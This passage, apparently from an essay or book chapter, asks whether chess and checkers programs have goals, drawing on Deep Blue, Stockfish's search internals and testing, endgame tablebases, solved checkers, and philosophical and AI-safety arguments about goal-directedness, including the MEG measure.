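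This conclusion goes too far, because the score has two sources. The rules of chess determine the value of a line that ends in checkmate, and only lines that stop earlier need an estimate. Shannon expected his program to give up its queen for a mate, which a program that cared about material for its own sake would have no reason to do. If the search could follow every line to the end, it would need no estimates, so it is reasonable to regard them as guesses about the result. On this reading, the program that wastes a pawn to "save" its bishop resembles a person who wants to win and misjudges the position.

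The comparison with a person is imperfect, however. A player who loses the bishop anyway can recognise that his judgement was bad *because* it didn't help him to win. Deep Blue's program didn't check its estimates against results, and people did that between games. In most middlegame searches, hardly any line ends in mate, and the program compares only estimates. In those positions, "it maximises the score" describes the program more exactly, and only that description predicts the blunders.

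Whether Deep Blue pursued the win or the score makes no difference to the three claims about learning. A fixed program that pursues a score is still pursuing something, and it didn't have to learn from its games to do so. To show that learning is necessary, one would have to argue that Deep Blue pursued neither.

### Following instructions

Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, would deny that Deep Blue pursued either. He discusses a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of advanced AI in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He treats a computer as a Turing machine, which reads its input and memory, carries out simple instructions, and produces an output. In his view, it has no wants, and "all it does is follow its instructions".

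Fortnow acknowledges that simple instructions can have results nobody can foresee. He cites Rice's theorem, which says that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its output has a given property, unless every program's output has that property or none does. But he warns against treating our failure to understand a program as evidence that it has desires. He thinks behaviour that looks goal-directed is a property of the program's training, and that treating the program as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

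The warning is sound, but the case for saying Deep Blue has goals rests on how the program chooses its moves, as it does for Shannon's design, and not on how hard the program is to predict. The builders knew how it chose its moves, and understanding that mechanism better strengthens the case.

The fact that Deep Blue follows instructions does not show that it has no aims. One of Fortnow's readers replied that what is instruction-following at a low level might count as agency at a higher one. Shannon described a program that picks legal moves at random, and that program also follows instructions. Its instructions make it do something different from what Deep Blue does, and describing both as Turing machines leaves out this difference.

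The word "only" raises a further problem. To say that Deep Blue followed a program is to describe its circuits at a higher level, leaving out the voltages. It did not read its instructions and decide to comply, as a clerk does. If a lower-level explanation made every higher-level one a mere metaphor, talk of the program would be a metaphor too, as Fortnow thinks talk of aims is. He could answer that the program is really in the machine, since engineers put it there and can read it back. But they can also read back the comparison of outcomes, because it is part of that program.

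This reply does not show that Deep Blue had wants in every sense. If wanting requires feeling something, nothing in the 1997 match suggests that Deep Blue wanted to win. But then Fortnow's argument would be about feeling, and it would apply equally to a machine that learned.

### Whose goal it was

Fortnow also says that goal-directed behaviour is not evidence of *independent* agency. This recalls Samuel's objection that a machine's apparent intentions are its programmer's. On that view, the goal was real but belonged to the people at IBM. IBM's *Deep Blue* describes the team's goal as a computer powerful enough to beat the world's best human player, and the machine seems to have been their means of achieving it.

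Dennett has discussed this objection using a much simpler machine, the device in an American vending machine that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. If the device is moved to Panama, where a local coin has the same size, weight and metal as the quarter, it works just as well with no internal changes. Yet accepting an American quarter now counts as an error, because the device's new owners want Panamanian coins. Its purpose is *derived*, meaning it depends on what people want from it. Many philosophers would say the same of a chess computer's goal of beating its opponent.

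Dennett accepts that such goals are derived but denies that this makes them second-rate. He imagines someone who wants to sleep until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect him while he sleeps. The builder can't foresee the dangers, so the robot has to form its own plans, some of which may go against his interests. All its goals derive from his. But on a familiar view of evolution, human beings are machines built by natural selection to preserve genes. Human goals would then be derived too, and derivation couldn't disqualify the robot's goals without disqualifying ours. Philosophers who believe that human minds have an original kind of purpose reject the comparison because engineers intend things and genes don't. That difference is real, but it doesn't by itself show that a goal intended by a designer isn't also the machine's own.

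The vending machine helps to separate two meanings of a machine's "goal": what its owners count as success, and the outcome its program steers it towards. The first can change without any change in the machine. Suppose IBM had secretly decided, halfway through the match, that it would rather lose, and had left Deep Blue alone. Deep Blue would have gone on finding moves that beat Kasparov, but by IBM's standard each win would have been a failure, just as accepting an American quarter is a failure for the vending machine in Panama.

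In *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the engineers' aims from Deep Blue's. The engineers wanted to beat Kasparov to become famous, win promotion and advance knowledge. Deep Blue searched the tree of possible moves and steered the chessboard. It would be a mistake to think that the engineers were searching the tree themselves, or that Deep Blue wanted them to be famous. The engineers' aims explain why Deep Blue's exist, but the two differ in content, so they can't be a single set of aims with one owner.

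Schaeffer and Plaat report that IBM valued its free publicity at over $250 million for the 1996 match, which Deep Blue lost, and at $500 million for the match it won. Even a defeat could therefore serve IBM's interests very well. Deep Blue's search did not take this benefit into account, because it scored positions only by what was on the board.

Yudkowsky and Soares find "wantlike" behaviour even in a thermostat, but say it lacks three components of planning: predicting consequences, searching through possible actions, and learning from how things turn out. They also describe digger wasps, which drag a cricket to the burrow and inspect the inside before taking the cricket in. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket away during the inspection, one wasp restarted the whole routine, and did so forty times. A wasp from another colony stopped inspecting after two or three repetitions,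 and looks more purposeful because it seems to learn. Between games, Deep Blue left to itself would have resembled the first wasp, since it could lose the same way twice. Within a game, it could change course without learning. When the queen move scored badly on a deeper search, the program rejected it without first having to play it and see it fail.

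## Stockfish: what changes inside a fixed program while it searches

Deep Blue could drop a bad move in the middle of a search without having learned anything. Stockfish is a less clear case because it stores a great deal while it searches, and some of what it stores changes how it treats positions it has not yet reached. Its code is public, so the claim that an engine "does not learn" can be checked against it. The current release is version 19, from September 2026. The relevant mechanisms are all in Stockfish's search code from 2025, although the developers often retune the exact numbers.

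### What one search stores

Stockfish searches in rounds, a method called *iterative deepening*. It looks one ply ahead, then starts again and looks two plies ahead, then three, and continues until its time runs out. The repetition helps because alpha-beta pruning saves the most work when the best move is searched first, and the best move from one round is a good guess for the next. Stockfish therefore tries that move first. It also starts each round on the assumption that the score will be close to earlier ones, and searches again with a wider range if it is not. The results also affect how long it thinks. If the same move has stayed best for several rounds, the program stops early, and if the score is falling it takes longer, much as Deep Blue did when its queen move failed low.

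Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so the program keeps earlier results in a hash table, also called a *transposition table*. According to Stockfish's code, each ten-byte entry holds part of the position's identifying number, the best move found, the score, the depth of the search behind that score, and a few other items, including the entry's age. The default table of 16 megabytes has room for about 1.6 million entries. When the search reaches a stored position again, it can often return the old score at once, provided the earlier search went deep enough. If that search was too shallow, the program still tries the stored move first. To make space, the program overwrites old and shallow entries before recent and deep ones.

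A *killer move* is a reply that refuted one move and may well refute others. If Black can answer a pawn push with a knight fork, the same fork probably works against White's other slow moves, so it is worth trying early. Older engines typically keep two killers for each ply and replace them as the search goes on. Stockfish used to do this too, but in the 2025 code the routine that orders moves receives no killers and relies on *history tables*, which apply the same idea more broadly.

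The simplest history table has one entry for each colour and each pair of squares a piece can move between. If a rook move from a1 to d1 refutes something anywhere in the search, its entry goes up. If the program tries the move and another proves better, the entry goes down. Further tables classify moves by the piece and the square it lands on, together with the piece captured, the arrangement of pawns or the moves just before. Stockfish's 2026 code for these tables updates an entry by the rule

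v ← v + b − v·|b| / D

where v is the stored number, b is the bonus (negative for a failure) and D is a limit, 7,183 in the simplest table. Starting from 0, a bonus of 1,000 raises v to 1,000, a second raises it to 1,861 and a third to 2,602. If we write a for |b|/D, the rule becomes v ← (1 − a)·v ± a·D, with the sign of b. That is a running average in which recent results count for more than old ones. Programs that learn from rewards use rules of the same form.

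The program uses the history tables to decide how deeply to search each move, as well as to order the moves. It searches moves with better records more deeply. If a quiet move's combined record is worse than −4,348 times the remaining depth, the program normally skips it. This is one reason Stockfish's search is so narrow. According to Stockfish's FAQ, version 15.1 averages about 1.5 moves per ply at great depths, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. The program returns to many of the skipped moves in later rounds, but it can take longer than plain minimax to find a short checkmate.

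The last kind of memory is *correction history*. Suppose the evaluation function gives White +2 in a position with locked pawns, but a search from that position finds only +0.5. The program then lowers a number it keeps for that arrangement of pawns. When it reaches another position with the same pawns, it uses that number to lower the evaluation. It keeps similar numbers for the placement of the knights and bishops, for the placement of each side's pieces, and for pairs of moves. Where the corrections are large, it also shortens its search less, so it searches more deeply where the evaluation function has been unreliable. The evaluation function itself does not change, and the transposition table stores the uncorrected score.

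### Which of these count as learning

Some of this is working state. During a search, the program keeps a stack of data about the line it is exploring, such as the current move at each ply, and overwrites it when it switches to another line. It resets one history table, for moves near the start of the search, every time it has to move. It resets the other tables less often, "usually before a new game" according to a comment in the 2025 code, so a number stored at move 20 can affect what it does at move 21.

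The transposition table lasts just as long but is easier to classify. Each entry concerns a single position, and the program could get much the same result by searching that position again, so the table mostly saves time.

The history and correction tables are different because they generalise. The program uses what it finds in the positions it has examined to change how it treats positions it has not. It seems fair to call this short-lived learning, which falls short of learning in the full sense only because the program discards the results so soon. The program generated the positions itself and nobody played them, but a person who works out at the board that a sacrifice fails, and then looks less hard at similar sacrifices, has also learned something without anything happening on the board.

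Stockfish normally clears its memory between games, when the "new game" command empties the transposition table and resets the histories. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20120630-0700* reproduces the June 2012 change that made the command clear the table. Marco Costalba, who wrote the change, explained that most engines seemed to do this, although the protocol for communicating with engines did not specify it. After the command, nothing from the last game affects the next, so Stockfish does not learn from one game to another.

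Clearing the tables between moves would weaken Stockfish, but probably not by much. The nearest measurements are for very small transposition tables, which lose results even during a search. Stockfish's *Useful data* reports that version 15.1 lost about 48 Elo points, for an expected score of 43 per cent, with a table of 1 megabyte instead of 64, in games of one minute a side plus 0.6 seconds a move. In games four times as long, the loss was about 95 points with 1 megabyte instead of 256, for an expected score of 37 per cent. Stockfish therefore still played nearly as well without most of its largest store, but the history tables were intact in these matches, so the results don't show how an engine with no memory at all would play.

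Stockfish prefers lines that end in checkmating the opponent whether its tables are full or empty. It compares moves by their outcomes even in the first round of its first search, when the tables hold nothing of use. It uses the tables to choose which lines to examine and how deeply. Shannon's design had the same preference and no such tables. So it would be wrong for a defender of the current-learning claim to say that Stockfish has a goal only because of its short-lived learning.

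Cruxis' *Hash Memory*, from the manual for the engine Houdini, describes a checkbox called "Never Clear Hash" that makes the engine keep its table from one game to the next. The user can also load a saved table from disk. Once the table carries over, what was working state becomes learning. On the current-learning claim, Houdini would have the goal of winning with the box ticked and might lack it with the box unticked. Yet it would play for a win in the same way in both cases, which makes the claim even harder to defend.

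### From a hand-written evaluation to a trained one

Up to version 11, released in January 2020, Stockfish scored positions with hand-written rules for material, pawn structure, king safety, mobility and other features. In August 2020 the developers added an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a type of network that Yu Nasu had invented two years earlier for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Version 12, released that September, was the first to include a network. The hand-written rules remained alongside it until version 16.

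Stockfish's *General terms* describes the hand-written evaluation as slightly faster than the neural network but much less accurate. In a tournament between versions 7 and 15, played at five seconds a side plus 0.05 seconds a move with an opening book that gives one side an advantage, version 12, which introduced the network, finished 174 Elo points above version 11. This was the largest gain between consecutive versions in the tournament; version 11 finished 32 points above version 10. Each release contains many changes, so the network may not account for all of the gain.

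The words "efficiently updatable" refer to running totals that the program keeps while it searches. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program adjusts these totals instead of computing everything again. When the developers switched this off in a test version, the program searched 46 per cent fewer positions per second and lost about 68 Elo points, although the network was the same. The weights stay fixed while the totals change with every move on the internal board. Since version 18, separate copies of Stockfish on one computer have been able to share a single set of weights in memory, which would make no sense if each copy adjusted the weights to suit its own games.

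Stockfish's developers trained the weights for version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions. All of them had been scored by a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, a separate engine that uses a much larger neural network. Much of the information about positions in the current Stockfish therefore comes from learning, including learning by another engine. A test of the learning-history claim has to use version 11 or earlier.

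### Fishtest

The history of even version 11 complicates matters, because Stockfish's developers use test games to decide whether a change is an improvement. They submit each change to Fishtest, a system that runs on volunteers' computers. Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* explains that each computer downloads the current program, the altered program and a book of openings, then plays the two programs against each other. By the time of version 16, the developers could use tens of thousands of processor cores for these tests.

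The number of games is not fixed in advance. The developers choose two hypotheses, for example that the change gains nothing and that it gains a few points. As results come in, the system divides their probability under the second hypothesis by their probability under the first and takes the logarithm. In the usual set-up, the change passes if this value reaches +2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. The games continue until it reaches one of these limits. The number 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19, which corresponds to a risk of error of about 5 per cent in each direction. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* calls this procedure a generalized sequential probability ratio test.

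Confirming a small improvement takes a very large number of games. In *SPRT questions*, Blass quotes a test that had reached 233,707 games, with 38,339 wins for the changed program, 37,483 losses and 157,885 draws, a lead of about 1.3 Elo points. The log-likelihood ratio was 0.72, so the test was still undecided.

A new network goes through the same procedure, first in fast games and then in slower ones, according to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*. Fishtest can also tune the program's parameters automatically with an algorithm called SPSA, which changes many of them at once at random and then shifts them in the direction that won more games. This is why the code contains many numbers, such as −4,348, that nobody would have chosen by reasoning about chess.

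Fishtest is older than Stockfish's neural network, so developers also used it to test hand-written versions. People wrote the rules of version 11, but those rules and their weights stayed in the program because they won games. A defender of the learning-history claim can reasonably call this learning by trial and error, with the whole project as the learner. In Butlin's theory, histories of selection help explain where goals come from, and the fact that each copy of version 11 was fixed is a weak reason to deny that it has such a history. A program that someone writes once and never adjusts based on its results is a clearer counterexample, even if it plays much worse.

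But Fishtest does not explain why Stockfish plays to win. The first version of Stockfish, which appeared in 2008 and was based on an earlier engine called Glaurung, already searched for checkmate. Fishtest could compare changes only because there was already a program that tried to win and could do it better or worse. Learning in Samuel's checkers program also depended on having a program that already tried to win.

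### What more time buys

If the program and its parameters stay the same, any improvement from giving it more time has to come from the search. The Stockfish project has measured this improvement in matches between two copies of the engine. One copy had eight minutes for the game plus 4.8 seconds a move, and the other had an eighth of that. In 1,000 games, the copy with more time won 561, lost 5 and drew 434, a lead of 218 Elo points with a margin of error of about 16. Eight times as much time is three doublings, so each doubling added about 73 points on average.

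Extra time adds more strength in faster games. Two matches give an estimate of the gain from 10 seconds to 80, which the developers did not test directly. With ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second a move, a copy that used eight processor threads beat a single-threaded copy by 327 points. The eight-thread copy lost by 66 points to a single-threaded copy that had eight times as much time. Adding the two margins gives about 393 points, or 131 for each doubling. The gain per doubling fell by almost half when the games became six times longer.

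The gain from each doubling shrinks partly because of draws, not only because search runs out of useful things to find. Strong engines draw most of their games from a level opening, and a draw hides a difference in quality. The FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, in which the winner is clearly better but the score corresponds to a lead of only about 60 Elo points. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reported tests of another engine, Gaviota, in which the gain per doubling shrank much less once he left out the draws. *Doubling of time control* quotes a rough estimate by Kai Laskos that, at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800, every game between two copies of the engine Komodo would end in a draw, so doubling the time would gain nothing. Even then, the longer search might find better moves, but its opponent would no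 longer make mistakes large enough to lose.

More time can also make up for a weaker program, up to a point. The developers played version 17 against version 14, giving the older version extra time. Each figure below is version 17's lead in Elo points over 71,680 games.

| Time for version 14 | Version 17 has 10 s + 0.1 s a move | Version 17 has 60 s + 0.6 s a move |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 165 | 164 |
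| 4 times as much | 42 | 88 |
| 6 times as much | 7 | 63 |
| 8 times as much | −18 | 46 |

In fast games, version 14 matches the stronger version when it has a little over six times as much time. In slower games it is still well behind with eight times as much, and the developers estimate that it would need about sixteen times as much to draw level. Both versions have trained networks, so these results don't compare hand-written evaluation with trained evaluation. They show that search and the rest of the program can partly replace each other, but that version 14 needs a larger multiple of its opponent's time when both sides think for longer.

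### A puzzle and a fortress

Endgame studies show much more about what a search finds in a particular position than average results over thousands of games do. These composed positions usually have only one way to win or draw, and the key moves often look pointless or bad. *Chess AI* (2021) compared Stockfish with Leela Chess Zero on Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous study from the late 1970s, and Stockfish did better.

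This result is unsurprising given how the two engines differ. Stockfish's small network can score a position in less than a millionth of a second, so the engine can examine a very large number of positions. Leela's larger network takes longer on each position, and the engine depends more on the quality of those scores. If a winning line passes through positions that look bad, an engine that relies mostly on its scores may abandon the line too soon. An engine that follows the line to its end does not need to score those positions correctly, because the result at the end overrides the earlier scores.

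The experiment is limited evidence for this. Leela searches too, so the puzzle compares two kinds of search and does not include an engine that plays without searching. The experimenters also used only one position, which they chose because it was hard, so we cannot infer from Stockfish's advantage there how the engines compare in ordinary play.

A *fortress* causes trouble for the opposite reason. In a fortress, the side with less material sets up a position that the other side cannot break into. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes one in which White's extra pieces can do nothing and Black only has to move his king back and forth. A beginner can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish scored it as winning for White, and according to the essay, Leela did no better.

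Searching a few plies deeper does not help. White still has his extra pieces in every position at the end of the search, so the evaluation function misjudges them all in the same way, and taking the minimum and maximum of those scores preserves the error. The search can correct it only by reaching a position where the result is certain. Here that depends on the fifty-move rule, under which a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. When the count starts from zero, that point is 100 plies away. The essay reports that Stockfish recognised the draw only when somebody played out enough moves to bring the rule within range of the search.

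One of the essay's readers suggested that Fishtest is partly responsible for the weakness with fortresses. Programmers know several ways to detect fortresses, but fortresses are rare, and detecting them has not added enough strength in test games to justify the extra code. If so, selecting changes by game results has made Stockfish good at the positions that decide games between copies of itself, and has left a weakness that almost never loses it points in those games.

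The weakness is probably smaller now. According to the January 2026 announcement of version 18, correction history and other refinements let the engine evaluate fortresses "significantly better". The developers do not say how much correction history contributed, but it could help. Once some lines have reached a draw under the fifty-move rule, the program can lower its scores for other positions with the same pawns, including those from which it has not found the draw. In that case the short-lived learning would do something that a somewhat deeper search could not.

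The fortress also bears on whether an engine pursues the win or the score. Since version 15.1, Stockfish has scaled its displayed score so that +1 means a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equal opponent. In a fortress, the true chance of winning against competent play is zero, however high the displayed score. An engine that misjudges a fortress as winning will keep moving its rooks and avoid repeating moves, which would draw the game. As with Berliner's doomed bishop, this looks like an attempt to win based on a misjudgement.

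## Endgame tablebases and solved checkers: perfect play without runtime search

An engine misjudges a fortress because it has to estimate who will win. When few pieces are left, it can look up the answer in an *endgame tablebase*, a table of the exact result of every position in some class of endgames, assuming perfect play by both sides. A short fixed program that chooses its moves from this table never turns a won position into a draw or a loss. It has no piece values and hardly looks ahead, which makes it a useful contrast to Deep Blue and Stockfish.

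### Working backwards from checkmate

Programmers build tablebases by *retrograde analysis*, which starts from the end of the game. With king and queen against king, for example, the board's symmetry means a program need consider only ten squares for the black king. That leaves at most 60 squares for the white king and 62 for White's queen, so there are at most 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements, each with either side to move.

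1. The program marks every position in which Black is checkmated. In one of them, Black's king is on d8 and White's queen is on d7, protected by the white king on c6.
2. It takes back White's last move in every possible way and marks the resulting positions as won in one ply. Putting the queen back on h7 gives one of these.
3. It takes back Black's moves. A position with Black to move is lost only if *every* legal move leads to a position already marked as won for White. Suppose the white king is on c6, the queen on h7 and the black king on c8. Black can move only to b8 or d8. The queen then mates on b7 or d7, so the program marks the position as lost in two plies.
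4. It takes back White's moves again. Here a single good move is enough. If the white king is on c5 and the other pieces are as before, White can play his king to c6, so the position is won in three plies.
5. The program repeats the third and fourth steps until it finds nothing new to mark. All the remaining positions are draws, such as those in which Black is stalemated or can safely take the queen.

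No win in this endgame takes more than ten moves. The program applied minimax to every position in the endgame at once, whereas an engine applies it to the tree below one position. The program used only the rules of chess, without game records or advice from players.

A capture or a promotion leads to a different endgame, whose table the program must already have. Seven-piece tables therefore depend on six-piece tables, and so on down to two bare kings.

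### Seven pieces and part of eight

Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free tablebase for all endgames with seven pieces, including the kings, in 2018. Revoof's announcement on the chess server Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, reports that the tablebase covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions and took five months to generate. It occupies 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position.

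The tablebase has two files for each combination of pieces. One gives the result of each position. The other gives the distance to the next capture or pawn move that keeps the win, or to checkmate if that comes first. The program needs the distance because, with only the results, it could move to a winning position at every turn and still never win, for instance by moving its queen back and forth. Measuring the distance to a capture or pawn move, rather than to mate, also helps the program win within the fifty-move rule.

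Some forced wins take hundreds of moves. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives the record for seven pieces as 549 moves to checkmate. The physicist Marc Bourzutschky later examined eight-piece endings without pawns and found one that takes 584 moves to reach mate or a winning capture. Mate takes at least that long, so this appears to be the longest forced win known. Both positions are draws under the fifty-move rule.

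Bourzutschky also helped to produce a partial eight-piece tablebase, described in Lichess' *Op1*. It covers only positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, and it excludes the most lopsided of these. Such positions make up 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions but about half of the ones players reach in practice. The tables are so large that Bourzutschky sent them across the Atlantic on three hard drives.

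### How checkers was solved

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, roughly the square root of the number in chess. After Arthur Samuel's program won a single game against a capable player in 1963, exaggerated reports led to claims that checkers was solved. It was not solved until 2007, when Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* a proof that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

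Their result is a *weak* solution, which gives the value of the starting position and a strategy for achieving it. A *strong* solution gives the value of every position, as a tablebase does for its endgames. A weak solution can leave out most of the game. A proof that Black can draw needs only one adequate move for Black in each position, though it must cover every reply by White. The researchers needed to solve only 19 of about 300 three-move openings.

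Checkers was solved by working from both ends of the game. Retrograde analysis produced a 237-gigabyte database with the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion in all. From the starting position, a manager program built a tree of positions whose values it needed and sent them to other programs to solve. These first ran Chinook, the research group's checkers engine, for about 15 seconds, searching 17 to 23 plies with alpha-beta. If that proved nothing, they spent 100 seconds on a method that concentrates on whichever position seems to need the least work to solve. Since checkers players must capture when they can, many lines soon reached ten pieces, and the program could look up the exact value in the database.

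The computation ran from 1989 to 2007, with a break of about five years, and used more than 200 processors at its peak in 1992. The final tree contained about 10^7 positions, and each required searching about 10^7 more, so the forward search examined roughly 10^14 positions.

The researchers did not store all of this, because a complete proof would have needed many tens of terabytes. The solution therefore still relies partly on search:

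| Stage of the game | What is stored | What the program does in play |
|---|---|---|
| Early moves covered by the proof | About 10^7 positions | Looks up the move |
| From the end of the stored tree to the endgame tables | Nothing | Searches again, for about two minutes each time |
| Ten pieces or fewer | The result of every position | Looks up the result |

The endgame tables do not record how far away a win is, so the program may also have to search to make progress. Schaeffer and colleagues add that if the opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof may not show how to exploit it. A program that only followed the proof would be steering towards not losing rather than winning.

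### Storage against search

The researchers also estimated what storage or search alone would have required. A table for the whole of checkers would take about 10^18 bytes, even with excellent compression. A pure alpha-beta search would have to examine about 10^21 positions, even on assumptions that they call "unreasonably optimistic". Combining the two reduced the search to about 10^14 positions and the storage to a few hundred gigabytes.

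Chess tablebases grow too quickly with each added piece to be extended to the whole game. There are about 3.8 × 10^16 positions with eight pieces, some 90 times as many as with seven, and Lichess describes a complete set of tables as "not on the horizon". A table for the whole game would need an entry for each of Shannon's 10^43 positions. At 0.35 bits each, it would be about 2 × 10^28 times the size of the seven-piece tablebase. In *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues name size and speed of access as the main limits on using endgame tables. Of the formats they compared, the one Guo and de Man used was the most compact but the slowest to query.

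An engine avoids storing a tablebase by searching only positions that can arise from the one on the board, but that search can still be too large. The 549-move win takes 1,097 plies. Even if each side had only two legal moves at every turn, alpha-beta would have to score more than 10^165 final positions to find the mate. The program could avoid most of this work by remembering every position it had already examined, but it would then be storing much of the tablebase. Engines such as Stockfish use both methods, searching forward from the middlegame and looking up the result when a line reaches an endgame they have tables for.

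### The table player and the tests of goal pursuit

The table player passes the plasticity-and-persistence test more completely than any engine. Ignoring the fifty-move rule, it wins from every won position in its tables, whatever the defender plays. But it passes only within a narrow range, and a player with only seven-piece tables cannot choose a move when there are eight pieces on the board.

A tablebase player also does well on Dennett's test. Someone without a copy of the table can predict that the player will win, but can't predict this from the mechanism, because the rule "look up the position" is useless without the entries. The seven-piece tables lead to the next winning capture or pawn move, so the player may take a rook when it could have given checkmate sooner. An observer who ascribes to it the goal of mating as quickly as possible will therefore predict the result correctly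 but sometimes get the moves wrong.

Whether the table player is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense depends on how the table is organised. Lichess's tables store a value for each position, so the server looks up every position that could follow the next move, and the player can choose the best. That is a runtime search one ply deep with an exact evaluation function. Another table could store the best move itself, and its player would compare nothing. Both players would make the same moves, and it would be strange if the file format alone determined whether each had a goal. The one-ply comparison therefore seems to matter little to whether a player has a goal. The program that built the table had already compared the lines of play, so the finished table resembles the bottle cap, whose designer did the searching.

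The table player has no history of learning either. Its values come from calculation, not experience, and each entry concerns a single position. If that calculation counted as learning, a printed table of logarithms would also have learned its contents. If the table player has the goal of winning, all three claims about learning are false. However, it is much easier to deny that the table player has this goal than to deny that Deep Blue does. Ashby's reply to the objection that all the choosing happened in advance doesn't help here, because a computer worked out the result of every position before the game began.

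### Behaviour or inner structure

The philosopher Ned Block used a table of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that behaviour cannot settle whether a system is intelligent, because that depends on how the system produces the behaviour. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Their machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the one it is having and gives the next line. It would pass any test based on conversations of that length, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster and that all the intelligence belonged to the programmers.

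Block's argument about intelligence can also be made about goals. Suppose a table player and a searching engine play king and queen against king with exactly the same moves. If the engine is trying to win and the table player is not, the difference must lie inside them. One could object that a grandmaster who has memorised this ending still wants to win it. But if his memory failed, he would try to work out a move, and a table player with a missing entry would not.

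Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, took the opposite view. He argued that people want to know whether a system is goal-directed so they can predict its other properties, such as whether it is safe. Since those properties depend only on what the system does, he reasoned, goal-directedness should too. Otherwise, two equally safe systems could differ in how goal-directed they were, and the prediction would fail.

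The fact that goals help us predict behaviour doesn't show that they are defined by it, since they may be among its *causes*. A fever likewise helps a doctor predict how a patient will feel, but that doesn't mean having a fever consists in feeling a certain way. Shimi accepted a similar objection and later called his original argument confused. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he still holds that what we want to understand is a range of behaviours, but he thinks we probably need to know about a system's structure to tell whether its behaviour falls within that range. His position now depends on whether anyone can describe the range precisely.

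Richard Ngo questioned whether the lookup table should affect the argument at all. He didn't see how anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that behaved identically unless they did much the same thinking. An infinite table could in principle produce the same behavior without that thinking, but Ngo considered it misleading to draw conclusions about finite systems from infinite ones. He compared it to telling a rocket engineer that he needs a new concept of length because objects change length near the speed of light.

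Endgame tablebases show that the table need not be infinite. For king and queen against king, there are programs that look up their moves and programs that choose them in other ways, and the two kinds can play identically. But Ngo was talking about general intelligence, and even for chess, a table covering the whole game would need too much storage for anyone to build. If a program plays well from positions of every kind, we can therefore infer that its structure lets it do something other than look up moves. Block could accept this, since he was asking what intelligence *is* and needed only a table that was possible in principle.

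The table player could be goal-directed in its behaviour but not in its mechanism. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* compares the problem to a distinction in computer science. A non-deterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and a deterministic one can imitate it. The imitation is then non-deterministic in its behaviour but not in its mechanism. Turing's program was perhaps the reverse of the table player, since it compared outcomes but played aimlessly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues make the related point that an apparent failure may come from limited ability and not from the lack of a goal.

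### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives Dennett's behavioural approach a mathematical form. It defines *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how much assuming that a system is pursuing a given goal helps to predict its choices.

The calculation starts with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. For every average utility that a system could achieve, one takes the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a set of model players at every level of skill, who are as unpredictable as their skill allows. One then finds the model player q that best predicts the system's actual policy π, and compares its predictions with a uniform guess among the n available moves:

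MEG(π) = max over q of E_π [ Σ ( log q(d) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions d, where q(d) is the probability q assigns to the move the system makes at d. E_π is the average over what the system does.

MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that can go left or right and sees which side the cheese is on. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model player does too, and the average logarithm of the model's predictions is −0.50. A uniform guess averages −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

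The scores can be higher in chess because there are more moves to choose from. Suppose a position has 16 legal moves and only one of them wins. A player who always finds it scores log 16, or about 2.77. If two moves win, the best model player splits its probability evenly between them, and the score falls to log 8, or about 2.08. The formula uses only the policy and the outcomes, so a player that searches for its moves and one that looks them up in a table get the same score if their policies are identical.

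Under MEG, a player who always makes the worst possible move can score as highly as one who always makes the best, because the utility function predicts both equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the first a negative score if this seems wrong. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. With the same utility function as before, every move by an engine in a lost position against a perfect opponent leads to the same result, so its moves from there on add nothing to its score, however long it delays the loss. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the question of how to distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it, a distinction MEG does not make in the lost position.

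MEG can distinguish a table player from a searcher if their policies differ somewhere. They differ on positions with more pieces than the table covers, and under changed rules like those in Shah's tic-tac-toe example, because only the searcher can handle these cases. A defender of the behavioural approach can therefore explain, without mentioning the searcher's structure, why it seems to have the better claim to a goal. But he has to decide which unfamiliar positions and rules should count, because the formula does not specify them.

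## AlphaGo Zero and the chess transformers: frozen networks with and without search

An endgame table lets a program play perfectly without searching, but only in positions the table contains. A neural network has no such entries and far fewer weights than the game has positions, so it has to respond to most positions without having processed them before. Many programs use such a network to guide a search. If we switch off the search and leave the weights unchanged, any loss of strength must come from the missing search.

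The AI company DeepMind published this comparison in 2017 for AlphaGo Zero, its program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### The search in AlphaGo Zero

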